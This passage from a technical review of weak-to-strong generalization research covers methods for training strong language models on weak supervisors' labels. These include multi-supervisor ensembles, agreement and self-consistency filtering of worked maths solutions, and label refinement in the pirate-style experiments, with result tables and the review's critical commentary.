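A person who writes an answer doesn't attach a probability to each word, so the hard-label result may be more relevant to human supervision. The chess students also trained on hard labels, and with the smallest supervisors they recovered almost none of the gap.

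### Five supervisors instead of one

The best slot-filling results came from combining all five supervisors. Cui and colleagues did this with a Bayesian method that keeps track of how much evidence the student has, as well as which option it favours. For each option $k$, the student outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$, its evidence for that option. If $\alpha_0$ is the total evidence and a supervisor chooses option $k$, the main part of the loss is

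$$L = \log\alpha_0 - \log\alpha_k = -\log\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}.$$

This is the ordinary loss, with $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$ as the student's probability. The method adds a penalty on evidence for the options that the supervisor did not choose. Evidence of 8 for one option and 2 for another gives the same probabilities as 40 and 10, but the penalty is higher for the larger numbers. If supervisors disagree about an example, their combined penalties push the student towards little evidence for any option. In slot filling, the method treats each token as a choice among all tokens in the vocabulary.

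| Training | SciQ | Slot filling |
|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Five supervisors, averaged losses, naive | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Five supervisors, averaged losses, confidence loss | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian, confidence loss | 0.83 | 0.67 |

On slot filling, most of the improvement came from having five supervisors. Training on all their answers and averaging the losses raised PGR from 0.40 to 0.61. The Bayesian method added another 0.06, which is well within the variation between runs. Its clearer advantage is that it still works with the confidence loss, which nearly halved the PGR of simple averaging.

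Several supervisors should help most when they make different mistakes, because the student then trains on scattered errors rather than one consistent wrong answer. Cui and colleagues found fairly low agreement among their supervisors on both tasks, especially slot filling.

The figure of 0.67 may also be a little optimistic. It depends on giving the supervisors different weights, from 0.1 to 0.3, based on their performance. The order of the weights matches how well students did when trained with the confidence loss on each supervisor alone, and measuring that requires correct answers. With equal weights, PGR was 0.59.

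Cui and colleagues then added a round of preference training. The student wrote several outputs for each request, and the supervisors scored each output by the probability they assigned to it. The student was then trained to prefer the highest-scoring output over the lowest-scoring one. All three runs improved, and average PGR rose from 0.668 to 0.705, which corresponds to an increase in F1 from 0.721 to 0.724.

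In joint decoding, another way of combining supervisors, each supervisor proposes five candidate answers, all the supervisors score every candidate, and the student trains only on the one that scores highest. PGR fell from 0.43 with three supervisors to 0.04 with five. TinyLlama's scoring caused most of the drop. When Cui and colleagues used it to propose answers but not to score them, PGR rose to 0.45. One poor scorer can spoil the only answer the student trains on, whereas a student that trains on all five supervisors' answers can still learn from the other four.

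The Bayesian method has not done well everywhere. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tests its own version of the method with three supervisors that differed mainly in their random starting points. On ImageNet, PGR was −0.24, compared with 0.62 for simple averaging. On in-distribution Amazon reviews, the method left students three to four points below their supervisors. This version may differ from the original in some important detail, but the kind of supervisor also seems to matter. When the supervisors were three different image models, the Bayesian method beat simple averaging on the three datasets with natural distribution shifts, although its average PGR was still only 0.05.

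### Combining supervisors one token at a time

Averaging losses gives the student several answers to each question. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *EnsemW2S*, instead have the supervisors write one answer together. Their method adapts AdaBoost, an older technique that trains a series of simple classifiers, each concentrating on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong:

1. They fine-tune a small model on questions with correct answers and check which tokens of the answers it gets wrong.
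2. They give those tokens more weight and train another copy of the small model on a sample that favours them. They repeat this for up to five rounds.
3. Each model gets a number of votes that depends on its error rate.
4. To answer a new question, all the models give probabilities for the next token. The method averages these according to the votes, picks a token, and passes it back to all the models before they continue.

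The votes needed a new formula. Standard AdaBoost gives a classifier no votes unless it is right more than half the time, which is too strict for a model that chooses among thousands of tokens. The usual correction for many classes has the opposite fault, because with a vocabulary that large it gives all the models nearly the same number of votes. If $\epsilon$ is a model's weighted error rate and $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ is the error rate of the same model before fine-tuning, Agrawal and colleagues use

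$$\text{votes} = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{\epsilon_{\text{pre}}}{1-\epsilon_{\text{pre}}}.$$

The number of votes is positive whenever fine-tuning has reduced the error rate. If the untuned model gets 60% of tokens wrong, a fine-tuned model that gets 50% wrong has 0.41 votes, and one that gets 40% wrong has 0.81.

The method could produce answers of any length, but Agrawal and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions. After the supervisors write an answer, the method replaces it with the closest option. The student trains on the text of that option and is scored on whether it gives the correct option a higher probability than the others. These experiments therefore fall between classification and open-ended generation, because the student trains on text but never has to write an answer itself.

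In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-3B supervised Qwen2.5-7B on science questions (ARC), questions about cause and effect (Quartz) and mathematics problems (Math-mc). The student trained on the weak labels together with the correct answers that the supervisors had learned from. It should therefore be compared with a strong model trained on those correct answers alone.

| Model | ARC | Quartz | Math-mc |
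|---|---|---|---|
| Single supervisor | 54.0% | 81.3% | 61.7% |
| Untuned strong model | 45.5% | 60.0% | 24.7% |
| Strong model, correct answers only | 56.0% | 83.5% | 62.9% |
| Student, with a single supervisor's labels | 56.7% | 85.0% | 62.9% |
| Student, with the combined supervisors' labels | 58.7% | 88.1% | 65.0% |
| Ceiling | 59.4% | 88.8% | 65.9% |

Adding labels from a single supervisor raised the strong model's score by 0 to 1.5 points over training on the correct answers alone. Adding labels from the combined supervisors raised it by 2 to 5 points, to within a point of the ceiling. This is good evidence that better weak labels help, but the experiment doesn't show how the strong model would do without any correct answers.

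In another set of experiments, Agrawal and colleagues left out the correct answers and used older Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The results were much worse. On randomly divided Quartz questions, which have two options each, the smallest supervisors did no better than guessing, and their students learned almost nothing. In all six pairings where the supervisor was clearly better than chance, the student scored below its supervisor. For example, Pythia-1.4B got 69.6% right and its 2.8-billion-parameter student got 67.9%, while the same student model reached 73.8% when trained on correct labels. Training on labels from the combined supervisors raised the student's score to 68.9%, slightly below Pythia-1.4B's own score.

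So even with only two options, a student trained on the text of an answer can fail to beat its supervisor. The format may not be the cause, since these models are small and old and the students went through the data five times. An earlier version of the paper, *EnsemW2S* (2025), also tests SciQ in its usual yes-or-no form, with GPT-2 models and some newer ones. When GPT-2-medium supervised GPT-2-large, PGR exceeded 1, meaning the student beat the ceiling model. But for the smallest and largest pairs, better supervisors did not produce better students even in that format.

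## Can a strong model learn to reason from a weak model's worked solutions?

A strong model can get better at reasoning by training on a weaker model's worked solutions, but training on all of them often helps little and sometimes hurts. The large gains come from keeping only the solutions that are probably right, or from using weak supervisors that have had reasoning training the student lacks. Most of the evidence is from mathematics, where a solution is many lines of free text but ends in an answer that a program can check.

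### Copying every solution

In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran one of the first tests, using models that are now old. The weak supervisors were Gemma-2b, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, and the student was Llama2-70b. Each supervisor trained on 7,000 GSM8K problems with correct solutions, then wrote solutions to another 7,000 for the student. The table gives accuracy on the test problems, where the strong ceiling was 72.0%.

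| Weak supervisor | Supervisor's score | Student, naive fine-tuning | Strong model prompted with four weak solutions | Student, selected solutions | Student, after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.2% | 29.0% | 56.5% | 56.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama2-7b | 33.8% | 42.4% | 59.1% | 62.6% | 68.2% |
| Mistral-7b | 59.5% | 61–62% | 61–62% | 68.4% | 72.2% |

After naive fine-tuning, the student outperformed its supervisor in all three cases, with a PGR between 0.08 and 0.22. By the usual definition, then, weak-to-strong generalization does extend to written solutions. But the student trained on Gemma's solutions scored far below the prompted strong model, and the Llama2-7b student fell short of it too, by 17 points. The Gemma student had 35 times as many parameters as its supervisor but scored only four points higher, which fits the worry that written labels make a supervisor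 easy to imitate.

### Agreement as a filter

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose has two stages. In the first, they look for weak solutions that are likely to be right, without using any correct answers:

1. They prompt the untuned strong model with four weak solutions and have it solve all the problems itself.
2. They keep a problem only if the supervisor and the strong model reach the same final answer.
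3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the strong model on both solutions to each of these problems.
4. On GSM8K, they repeat the selection once, this time comparing the answers of two newly trained students. One of these trained on the supervisor's selected solutions and the other on the strong model's own.

Agreement is much better evidence here than on a two-answer task. Suppose two models each get 60% of problems right and make independent mistakes. With only two possible answers, they agree 52% of the time, and 69% of their shared answers are right. If their mistakes are spread evenly over 20 wrong numbers instead, 98% of their shared answers are right. Real models also share mistakes, such as overlooking the same word in a problem, and this strong model had just read four of the supervisor's solutions, but having many possible answers still makes this kind of filter stronger.

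With Gemma as the supervisor, selection raised the student's score from 29.0% to 56.0%, which only matched the score from prompting. With the other two supervisors, selection beat prompting by 3.5 and about 7 points.

### Preference training on contrasts

The second stage uses weak solutions that are probably wrong. The student solves each problem several times, and if enough attempts (say, 60%) reach the same answer, that answer is treated as correct. Each training pair combines a weak solution with one of the student's own, and only one of the two reaches that answer. Preference training then makes the student more likely to produce the solution that reaches it and less likely to produce the other.

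In one problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The supervisor left out the doubling and answered 15. The student repeatedly answered 25, so it was trained to prefer its own solution over the supervisor's.

This stage added 4 to 8 points on GSM8K. On the harder MATH problems it added 1 to 2 points, for final scores of 15% to 17% against a ceiling of 17.8%. The gains on MATH came from a preference method called ORPO, while the better-known DPO lowered all three scores. On OlympicArena, the set of very hard problems, the full procedure reached 15.7% and naive fine-tuning 12.5%, a difference of ten questions out of 313.

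The weak solutions did contribute something, because the score did not improve when Yang and colleagues built the pairs entirely from the student's own attempts (62.4%, against 62.6% before). But by this stage the supervisor mostly supplies mistakes to avoid, while the student's majority answer determines what counts as correct. If the student is consistently wrong about something, this procedure will not correct it.

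The final GSM8K scores are 7 to 11 points higher than the prompted strong model's. The smallest gain, with Gemma, disappears if the prompt contains the more carefully selected solutions, with which the untuned model scored 64.1%.

### Worked solutions and bare answers

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reasoning in a weak label helps or the final answer is enough. On GSM8K, they compared weak labels that were chains of thought, meaning step-by-step solutions, with weak labels that gave only the final answer.

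| Weak labels | Supervisor | Student, naive fine-tuning | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 0.07 |
| Bare answers | 14.6% | 13.6% | 30.9% | −0.06 |

(The caption says these are DeepSeek models, but the chain-of-thought scores match the paper's runs with Llama 3, in which an 8-billion-parameter model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one.)

Shi and colleagues conclude that weak-to-strong generalization on reasoning tasks depends on chains of thought, perhaps because the student can tell which steps are right and learn how to break a problem down. But out of 1,319 problems, the student solved only about 5 more than its supervisor with chains of thought and about 13 fewer with bare answers, and chance could explain either difference. Their results show much more clearly that writing out the steps helps every model, including the supervisor and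 the ceiling model. A model that has to answer immediately must do all the arithmetic at once, and about 85% of the supervisor's bare answers were wrong.

They ran the same comparison on MATH, but the supervisor and ceiling scores printed for bare answers are identical to those for GSM8K. This is probably a copying error, and it makes the PGR meaningless.

### Filtering by self-consistency

Shi and colleagues also filter by agreement, but between repeated attempts by one model. The supervisor attempts each problem ten times, and its confidence, or self-consistency, is the share of attempts that reach the most common answer. The student trains only on problems where this confidence is above a threshold. It then attempts each discarded problem about ten times, and the ones it answers consistently go back into the training set for a fresh copy of the strong model.

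| Models and test | Supervisor | Naive fine-tuning | Filtered | Filtered, with reused problems | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 19.6% |

Filtering alone added 4 to 9 points, and reusing the discarded problems added another 1 or 2. Three of the four final students beat the ceiling model.

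These results are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of a range of thresholds, chosen by test score. On the full MATH test of 5,000 problems, the DeepSeek student that scored 21.8% on the usual 500 scored 20.9%, while the ceiling model's score rose to 20.1%, so the student's PGR fell from 1.27 to 1.07. The gains over naive fine-tuning are too large to be explained by the choice of threshold, but the gains over the ceiling model may not be.

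A stricter filter isn't always better. When the supervisor had to give the same answer ten times out of ten, the Llama 3 student scored only 22.6% on MATH, lower than its supervisor. The weak labels that pass such a filter are more accurate, but they belong to easier problems. As the threshold rose, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.5 to 2.7 on MATH's five-point scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Student models trained only on easy chess puzzles also failed to improve on hard ones.

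The same method helped less on the two-answer version of SciQ. With Qwen-14B as the student, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.7%, and PGR from 0.50 to 0.61. This may be partly because naive fine-tuning already works well there. Confidence is also less informative when there are only two possible answers.

### When the student relabels everything

Reusing problems helps only if the student's new solutions to them are also filtered. On GSM8K, adding all of the Llama 3 student's new solutions lowered the score from 80.1% to 78.8%, while adding only the consistent ones raised it to 81.5%.

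Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, found the same thing on a broader mix of tasks. They trained Qwen1.5 models on eight datasets at once, including GSM8K, SCAN (in which the model turns a command into a sequence of actions), and short-answer questions on science, common sense and logic. When a trained student relabelled all the data for a second copy of the strong model, the second copy did worse. Training on a mix of the student's and the supervisor's labels worked better than training on the student's alone, but worse than training on the supervisor's alone. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because a model that trains on its own answers becomes more confident in them whether or not they are right.

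Their alternative is to train a classifier to recognise good labels. Its positive examples are answers that the supervisor and student agree on, and its negative examples are the student's answers where they disagree. The student trains first on all the weak labels, then on those the classifier accepts. With a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters, this method raised PGR from about 0.3 to about 0.5. PGR stayed above 0.3 when a 32-billion-parameter model supervised a 72-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages over all eight datasets, so they are weak evidence about worked solutions in particular.

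One student trained on all eight skills did about as well as eight students trained on one each. Removing the GSM8K data, or replacing it with labels from an even weaker model, hardly affected the other skills. That suggests that improving a student's mathematics labels won't make it better at, say, science questions.

### Small supervisors that reason at length

The most striking results come from *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). The supervisors had already been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This tends to produce longer and more careful solutions. The students, Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, had not had this training.

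Yuan and colleagues measure "reasoning gap recovered", which is PGR with the strong model's own score after reinforcement learning as the ceiling. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 60.2% before any of this training and 80.2% after reinforcement learning. Its results after ordinary fine-tuning on weak solutions follow.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Student, all solutions | Student, only solutions with correct answers |
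|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |

The paper's headline claim that weak supervision recovers 94% of what reinforcement learning achieves comes from the 79.0% result. That result depends on knowing which of the supervisor's answers are correct, and weak-to-strong training is supposed to work without that knowledge. With all the solutions, correct or not, the figure is 58%.

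Training on all of the smallest supervisor's solutions recovered 41% of the reasoning gap but left the student 8 points below its untuned score.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, the student improved on both its supervisor and its own starting point, even without a filter. But calling this supervisor "weak" is a little misleading. It was almost as accurate as the untuned student, and it had learned to write out long solutions, which the student had not. Yuan and colleagues show how much this matters by using a 32-billion-parameter supervisor that had not been through reinforcement learning. Its student scored 67.2% on MATH and 40.0% on AMC, a contest with 40 problems, while the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor's student scored 71.2% and 52.5%. The larger supervisor's student did worse even though the larger supervisor was itself much better at AMC problems (42.5% against 27.5%).

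After the student trained on the small supervisor's solutions, its own solutions on AMC grew from an average of 883 tokens to 1,546, compared with 1,122 after reinforcement learning.

### Solutions with wrong answers

Yuan and colleagues also trained students only on solutions with wrong final answers. The table shows average accuracy on five tests, four in mathematics (one of which also covers science) and one in graduate-level science.

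| Student and supervisor (parameters) | Untuned | All solutions | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, taught by 1.5 billion | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 14 billion, taught by 7 billion | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| 32 billion, taught by 14 billion | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Training on solutions with wrong answers produced between 65% and 83% of the improvement that training on solutions with correct answers did. This could not happen on a two-answer task, because a student trained only on wrong labels would learn to give the wrong answer every time.

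A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain useful reasoning. One problem asks for the last digit of a count that works out as $2^{10} + 3^{10} + \dots + 11^{10}$. The weak supervisor derived this sum correctly but then wrote that $5^{10}$ ends in 0 instead of 5, so it answered 0 when the correct answer was 5. The untuned student made a much worse mistake. It set the count equal to $3^{10}$, wrote a short program to compute it, and answered 9. After training on the supervisor's solutions, the student set up the problem as the supervisor had and got the right answer.

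### Successful and failed actions

A solution can also be a series of actions. Ye and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments: an online shop, a science laboratory and a household. One shopping task was to find a nutmeg-coloured concealer for sensitive skin that costs less than $40. The weak model, Llama2-7b, learned from expert demonstrations and then attempted each training task several times. The student was Llama2-13b.

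The method merges the attempts at a task into a tree, where two attempts share a branch until they take different actions. Ye and colleagues use the tree for preference training on pairs of attempts that start the same way and then diverge, with one scoring higher. They also search the tree for the most successful path and train the student to imitate it. The table gives average scores out of 100.

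| Model | Shop | Laboratory | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong model, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Student, preference pairs | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Student, best paths | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

The students outperformed the strong model trained on expert demonstrations. But in this setup the supervisor only supplies the attempts, and the environment scores them. Training a student with information about which of many weak attempts succeeded gives it much better supervision than relying on the supervisor's judgment.

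The paper's results favor imitating success, although its title emphasizes learning from failure. In the household environment, Llama3-8B scored 59.7 after training on expert demonstrations, 60.4 after preference training on random pairs, 61.9 after preference training on pairs from the tree, and 65.7 after imitating the best paths. Failed attempts may help identify those paths, but the student doesn't train on the failures.

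### Transferring what the small model learned

If a small model's reinforcement learning is what makes it a useful supervisor, it may be better to transfer the effect of that training than the model's solutions. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, compare the small model before and after reinforcement learning. If $w_{\text{before}}$ and $w_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that the two versions give to a token $v$ after the text $s$, the reward for that token is

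$$r(v) = \log w_{\text{after}}(v \mid s) - \log w_{\text{before}}(v \mid s).$$

If reinforcement learning raised the probability of writing "check" at some point from 10% to 20%, the reward is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If it left the probability unchanged, the reward is zero, however likely the small model is to write that word. The student writes its own solutions, and training raises the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. A penalty of strength $\alpha$ keeps the student close to its original behavior. In the ideal case, its new probability for a solution $y$ is

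$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(y)\left(\frac{w_{\text{after}}(y)}{w_{\text{before}}(y)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a solution that reinforcement learning made three times as likely in the small model also becomes three times as likely in the student, relative to solutions whose probability it did not change. The small model's other tendencies and limits cancel out.

Reinforcement learning had raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, from 28.5% to 51.3%. A 7-billion-parameter student already scored 56.7%. Training it to imitate the small model's final behavior lowered its score to about 50%, but transferring the change that reinforcement learning had made in the small model raised it to 63.1%. The same transfer raised Qwen3-4B's score from 72.5% to 77.6%. The AIME has only 30 problems, but all three students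 that Feng and colleagues tested with this small model improved on both the 2024 and 2025 contests.

This is some of the best evidence that a weak model can improve a student that is already better than it is. But it is also further from the situation the small model is meant to represent, because the reward requires token probabilities from two versions of the supervisor, which a person doesn't have, and because the useful change came from a program that checked the small model's answers.

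*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) transfers a small model's training to a stronger model without changing the stronger model. Two copies of the small model first take turns continuing one chain of thought. One copy stays fixed and writes the final answer, while reinforcement learning trains the other to write reasoning that helps the fixed copy succeed. The stronger model then replaces the fixed copy. The two models exchange only text, so they can come from different families.

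Adding a trained partner made little difference with small models. Qwen3-4B scored 96.9% on mathematics problems alone and 96.1% with a trained 1.7-billion-parameter partner. On logic questions, its score rose from 81.2% to 82.8% with the partner, a difference of two questions out of 128. An untrained partner lowered both scores.

The results were better on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The "weak" model was Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters. It raised the best score of the much larger Inkling from 78.1% to 81.6%, that of Kimi K2.6 by 11.5 points, and that of Nemotron 3 Ultra by 5 or 18 points, depending on how long it could reason. Some of the gains for Kimi and Nemotron may come from prompting for a final answer when the reasoning reaches its length limit, since a model working alone had to finish within that limit.

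Allspark resembles having a weak model critique a strong model's work. It doesn't meet Burns and colleagues' definition of weak-to-strong generalization, because the strong model never trains on weak labels.

### Format or correct content?

A worked solution could teach the student how to lay out its reasoning, or it could teach correct mathematics. The experiments with wrong answers suggest that layout accounts for much of the gain, and so do the scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test included in those averages. The untuned 7-billion-parameter student got 14.1% on GPQA. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so a model can only score that low if it often fails to give a usable answer. The student got 35.9% after training only on mathematics solutions with wrong answers, which can't have taught it much science.

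The correctness of the solutions matters too. When Yuan and colleagues removed solutions with wrong answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor's output, the student's MATH score rose from 52.0% to 69.2%, even though it trained on fewer examples. The layout of the solutions was presumably much the same in both sets, so it probably doesn't explain the gain.

The steps in a solution matter as well as the final answer. In their first round of selection with Gemma, Yang and colleagues trained one student on Gemma's solutions and another on the strong model's own solutions to the same problems, with the same final answers. The first student scored 42.9% and the second 59.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the strong model's steps were more accurate and that its format may have been better. None of these experiments separates the effect of accuracy from that of format, which would require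 solutions with the same layout but deliberately wrong steps.

Most likely, the solutions elicit ability the student already has, prompting it to reason step by step and finish with an answer while it draws most of the mathematics from its pretraining. If so, the more wrong steps the solutions contain, the more they interfere with this process.

Nearly all the successful methods also rely on a final answer that is easy to compare. They check whether two models agree on it, whether one model reaches it repeatedly, or whether it matches the answer key. Yang and colleagues tried supervising the individual steps in early experiments, but this helped only a little because the steps contained so many errors. An explanation of why alpha decay is the least dangerous kind would be even harder to filter. Two models might agree on "alpha decay" while one gives a false reason, and a filter that compares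 final answers would keep both explanations.

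## What happens when a strong model is trained on a weak model's free-form answers?

A strong model that trains directly on a weak model's written answers usually picks up their style but becomes less accurate. It often still does better than the weak model. Having the strong model rewrite the weak answers before training on them prevents much of the loss in accuracy. The evidence for this comes mostly from tasks where the model is meant to learn a style.

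The most direct tests are the pirate experiment and several related ones. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues first described them in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), which they later expanded into the conference paper *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*.

### Right concept, wrong content

The theory behind these experiments treats the strong model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as the voice of a helpful assistant and the voice of a pirate. Given a question, the model infers a concept and then answers with all the knowledge it has. If $p_k(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ under concept $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight the model gives to that concept, then

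$$p_{\text{strong}}(y\mid x) = \sum_k \alpha_k\,p_k(y\mid x).$$

Training aims to move all of the strong model's weight to the right concept, here a pirate voice, without changing its answers under that concept. Before tuning, GPT-3.5 can name the actor who played Billy the Kid but gives almost no weight to the pirate voice. Falcon, the weak supervisor, uses the pirate voice but names the wrong actor.

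To prove anything about naive fine-tuning, Somerstep and colleagues simplify further. An answer becomes a single number, and each concept becomes a list of coefficients that turns the question into that number. With many weak labels, the student's coefficients are on average

$$\beta_{\text{student}} = \gamma\,\beta_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\,\beta_{\text{untuned}},$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when training pulls harder towards the weak labels. The student's squared distance from the target is then at least

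$$\gamma^2 E_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)^2 E_{\text{untuned}} + \gamma(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)(1-\rho).$$

Here $E_{\text{weak}}$ and $E_{\text{untuned}}$ are the squared distances of the weak supervisor and the untuned strong model from the target. The weight that the untuned model gives to the right concept is $\alpha$, and $\rho$ measures how closely the weak model's version of the concept matches the true one (1 is a perfect match). None of the three terms can be negative, so the student can reach the target only by copying a perfect supervisor or by starting from a model that already uses the right concept.

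Suppose there are two concepts, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.8$. The untuned model's error is then 0.98 and the supervisor's is 0.40. The bound reaches its minimum of 0.31 when $\gamma$ is about 0.73. The student can beat its supervisor, but it can't remove much more than a fifth of the supervisor's error, however many weak labels it gets.

This is much more pessimistic than some of the results for classification, largely because the output is continuous. On a two-answer task, a student that is 70% confident in the correct option still picks it, so the remaining 30% doesn't reduce its accuracy. Wu and Sahai's student, for example, only has to get a sign right. A continuous output has no threshold to remove small errors, so a student that moves part of the way towards a biased supervisor stays partly wrong. Written text is somewhere in between, because an actor's name is either right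 or wrong but an answer can be more or less thorough and careful.

The same framework suggests that we could avoid this problem if we knew how the strong model would answer under each concept. We could then look for the mixture of those answers closest to the weak model's. The supervisor's errors would matter only where they resembled a change of concept. For example, naming John Wayne instead of Paul Newman doesn't make an answer sound more or less like a pirate, so that error wouldn't affect the result.

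### Rewriting the weak answers

Nobody can list all the concepts in a large language model, so the practical method has the model infer the concept from examples in its prompt. It is a form of label refinement, in which the strong model replaces the weak labels before training on them:

1. The weak supervisor answers all the training questions.
2. For each question, the experimenters prompt the strong model with several other questions and their weak answers. The pirate experiment used five.
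3. The strong model writes its own answer to the question, without seeing the weak answer to it.
4. The experimenters fine-tune the strong model on these new answers.

When GPT-3.5 was shown a few of the weak model's pirate-style answers and then asked the question about *The Left Handed Gun*, it copied the style from the examples but used its own knowledge to name Paul Newman. The version of GPT-3.5 trained on answers rewritten this way could also find rhymes for "instruct" again, offering "destruct" and "conduct" in the same pirate style.

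In the theory, each example in the prompt is evidence about which concept to use. Suppose GPT-3.5 initially gives the pirate voice a probability of 1%, and each weak answer is ten times as likely to come from a pirate as from an assistant. Five answers multiply the odds by 100,000 and raise the probability to 99.9%. With $m$ weak examples in each prompt and $n$ rewritten answers to train on, the student's error is at most roughly

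$$C_1\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + C_2 e^{-cm},$$

where $d$ is the number of input features, $\sigma^2$ is the random variation in the strong model's answers, and $C_1$, $C_2$ and $c$ are constants. Both terms can become as small as desired, unlike the bound for naive fine-tuning. A related theorem covers text written token by token. It requires the weak examples to set the right concept apart from the others by more than their own errors obscure it.

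In a variant called infer-and-respond, the strong model reads a batch of the weak model's answers, infers their style and states it in one sentence, and then answers the questions with that sentence as an instruction.

### What the pirate students learned

The training set for the pirate experiment was only 100 questions from a public collection called Dolly. The tests included 100-question versions of TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The students were not told to talk like a pirate. The table gives the GPT-3.5 student's scores from the early version of the paper, in which GPT-4 rated every answer 20 times for content and style on a scale from 1 to 10.

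| Answers used for training | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 8.81 | 1.01 | 9.31 | 1.09 |
| Llama-2-7B's own | 6.77 | 9.50 | 8.60 | 9.34 |
| Falcon 7B's own | 4.41 | 7.83 | 4.93 | 7.28 |
| Rewritten, with Llama's as examples | 8.74 | 9.40 | 9.15 | 7.09 |
| Rewritten, with Falcon's as examples | 8.66 | 7.72 | 9.21 | 5.52 |
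| Infer-and-respond, from Llama's | 8.16 | 9.66 | 9.16 | 9.11 |
| Infer-and-respond, from Falcon's | 8.29 | 9.67 | 9.28 | 9.44 |

Naive fine-tuning passed the weak model's style on to the strong model and lowered the strong model's content score every time, and the worse supervisor lowered it more. The student trained on Llama's answers scored two points below the untuned strong baseline but probably still beat its supervisor. A chart in the conference version shows the weak models' own content scores on TruthfulQA between roughly 2.5 and 4.5, though a different judge model, GPT-4o, gave those ratings.

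Refinement kept the content score close to the untuned model's. With 100 questions per test, differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance, but the drops from naive fine-tuning are far too large for that. Refinement passed on the style less reliably. On a third test, which used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, students trained on answers rewritten from examples did not talk like pirates at all. Somerstep and colleagues attribute this to the difference between those questions and the training questions. Naive fine-tuning on Llama's answers did even worse on this test, lowering the student's content score from 8.99 to 7.62 and leaving its style score at 1.05.

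The conference version compares refinement with two of the remedies that Burns and colleagues proposed. These are the results on TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7B as the supervisor:

| Method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Stand-in for the confidence loss | 7.92 | 2.38 |

The experimenters used a stand-in for the confidence loss, presumably because they trained their students through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and could not change the loss. Bootstrapping and the stand-in behave like the two ends of the blend in the theorem. Bootstrapping left the student's answers close to the weak model's in both style and content, while the stand-in barely changed the student. Only refinement scored well on both style and content.

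### Why content suffers along with style

The loss of content is a little puzzling because students usually overcome scattered errors. Every training answer was written in pirate speak, but the factual errors varied from answer to answer. The test questions also differed from the training questions, so the students had little chance to repeat specific mistakes.

More likely, the strong models learned a general habit of answering carelessly. When asked how porcupines attack, a GPT-3.5 model trained on Falcon's answers replied in a pirate's voice that they shoot their quills at their enemies, which is a myth, and acted out firing quills at the user. The answer scored 3.15 for content and 8.25 for style. GPT-3.5 could presumably have answered correctly, since the untuned model did well on TruthfulQA. The training seems to have taught it to answer as Falcon would. That would also explain why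 a worse supervisor lowers the content score more.

The scores may exaggerate this effect. The judge's instructions define content as including depth, creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy, so a short joke can lose content points without containing a false statement. The judge also gave both ratings in one reply, so the style may have influenced the content rating.

A weaker model that imitates a stronger one can also learn its style without its accuracy. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned to sound as fluent and confident as ChatGPT but were less factual. Those models lacked the knowledge behind the answers they imitated, whereas GPT-3.5 had the knowledge but stopped using it.

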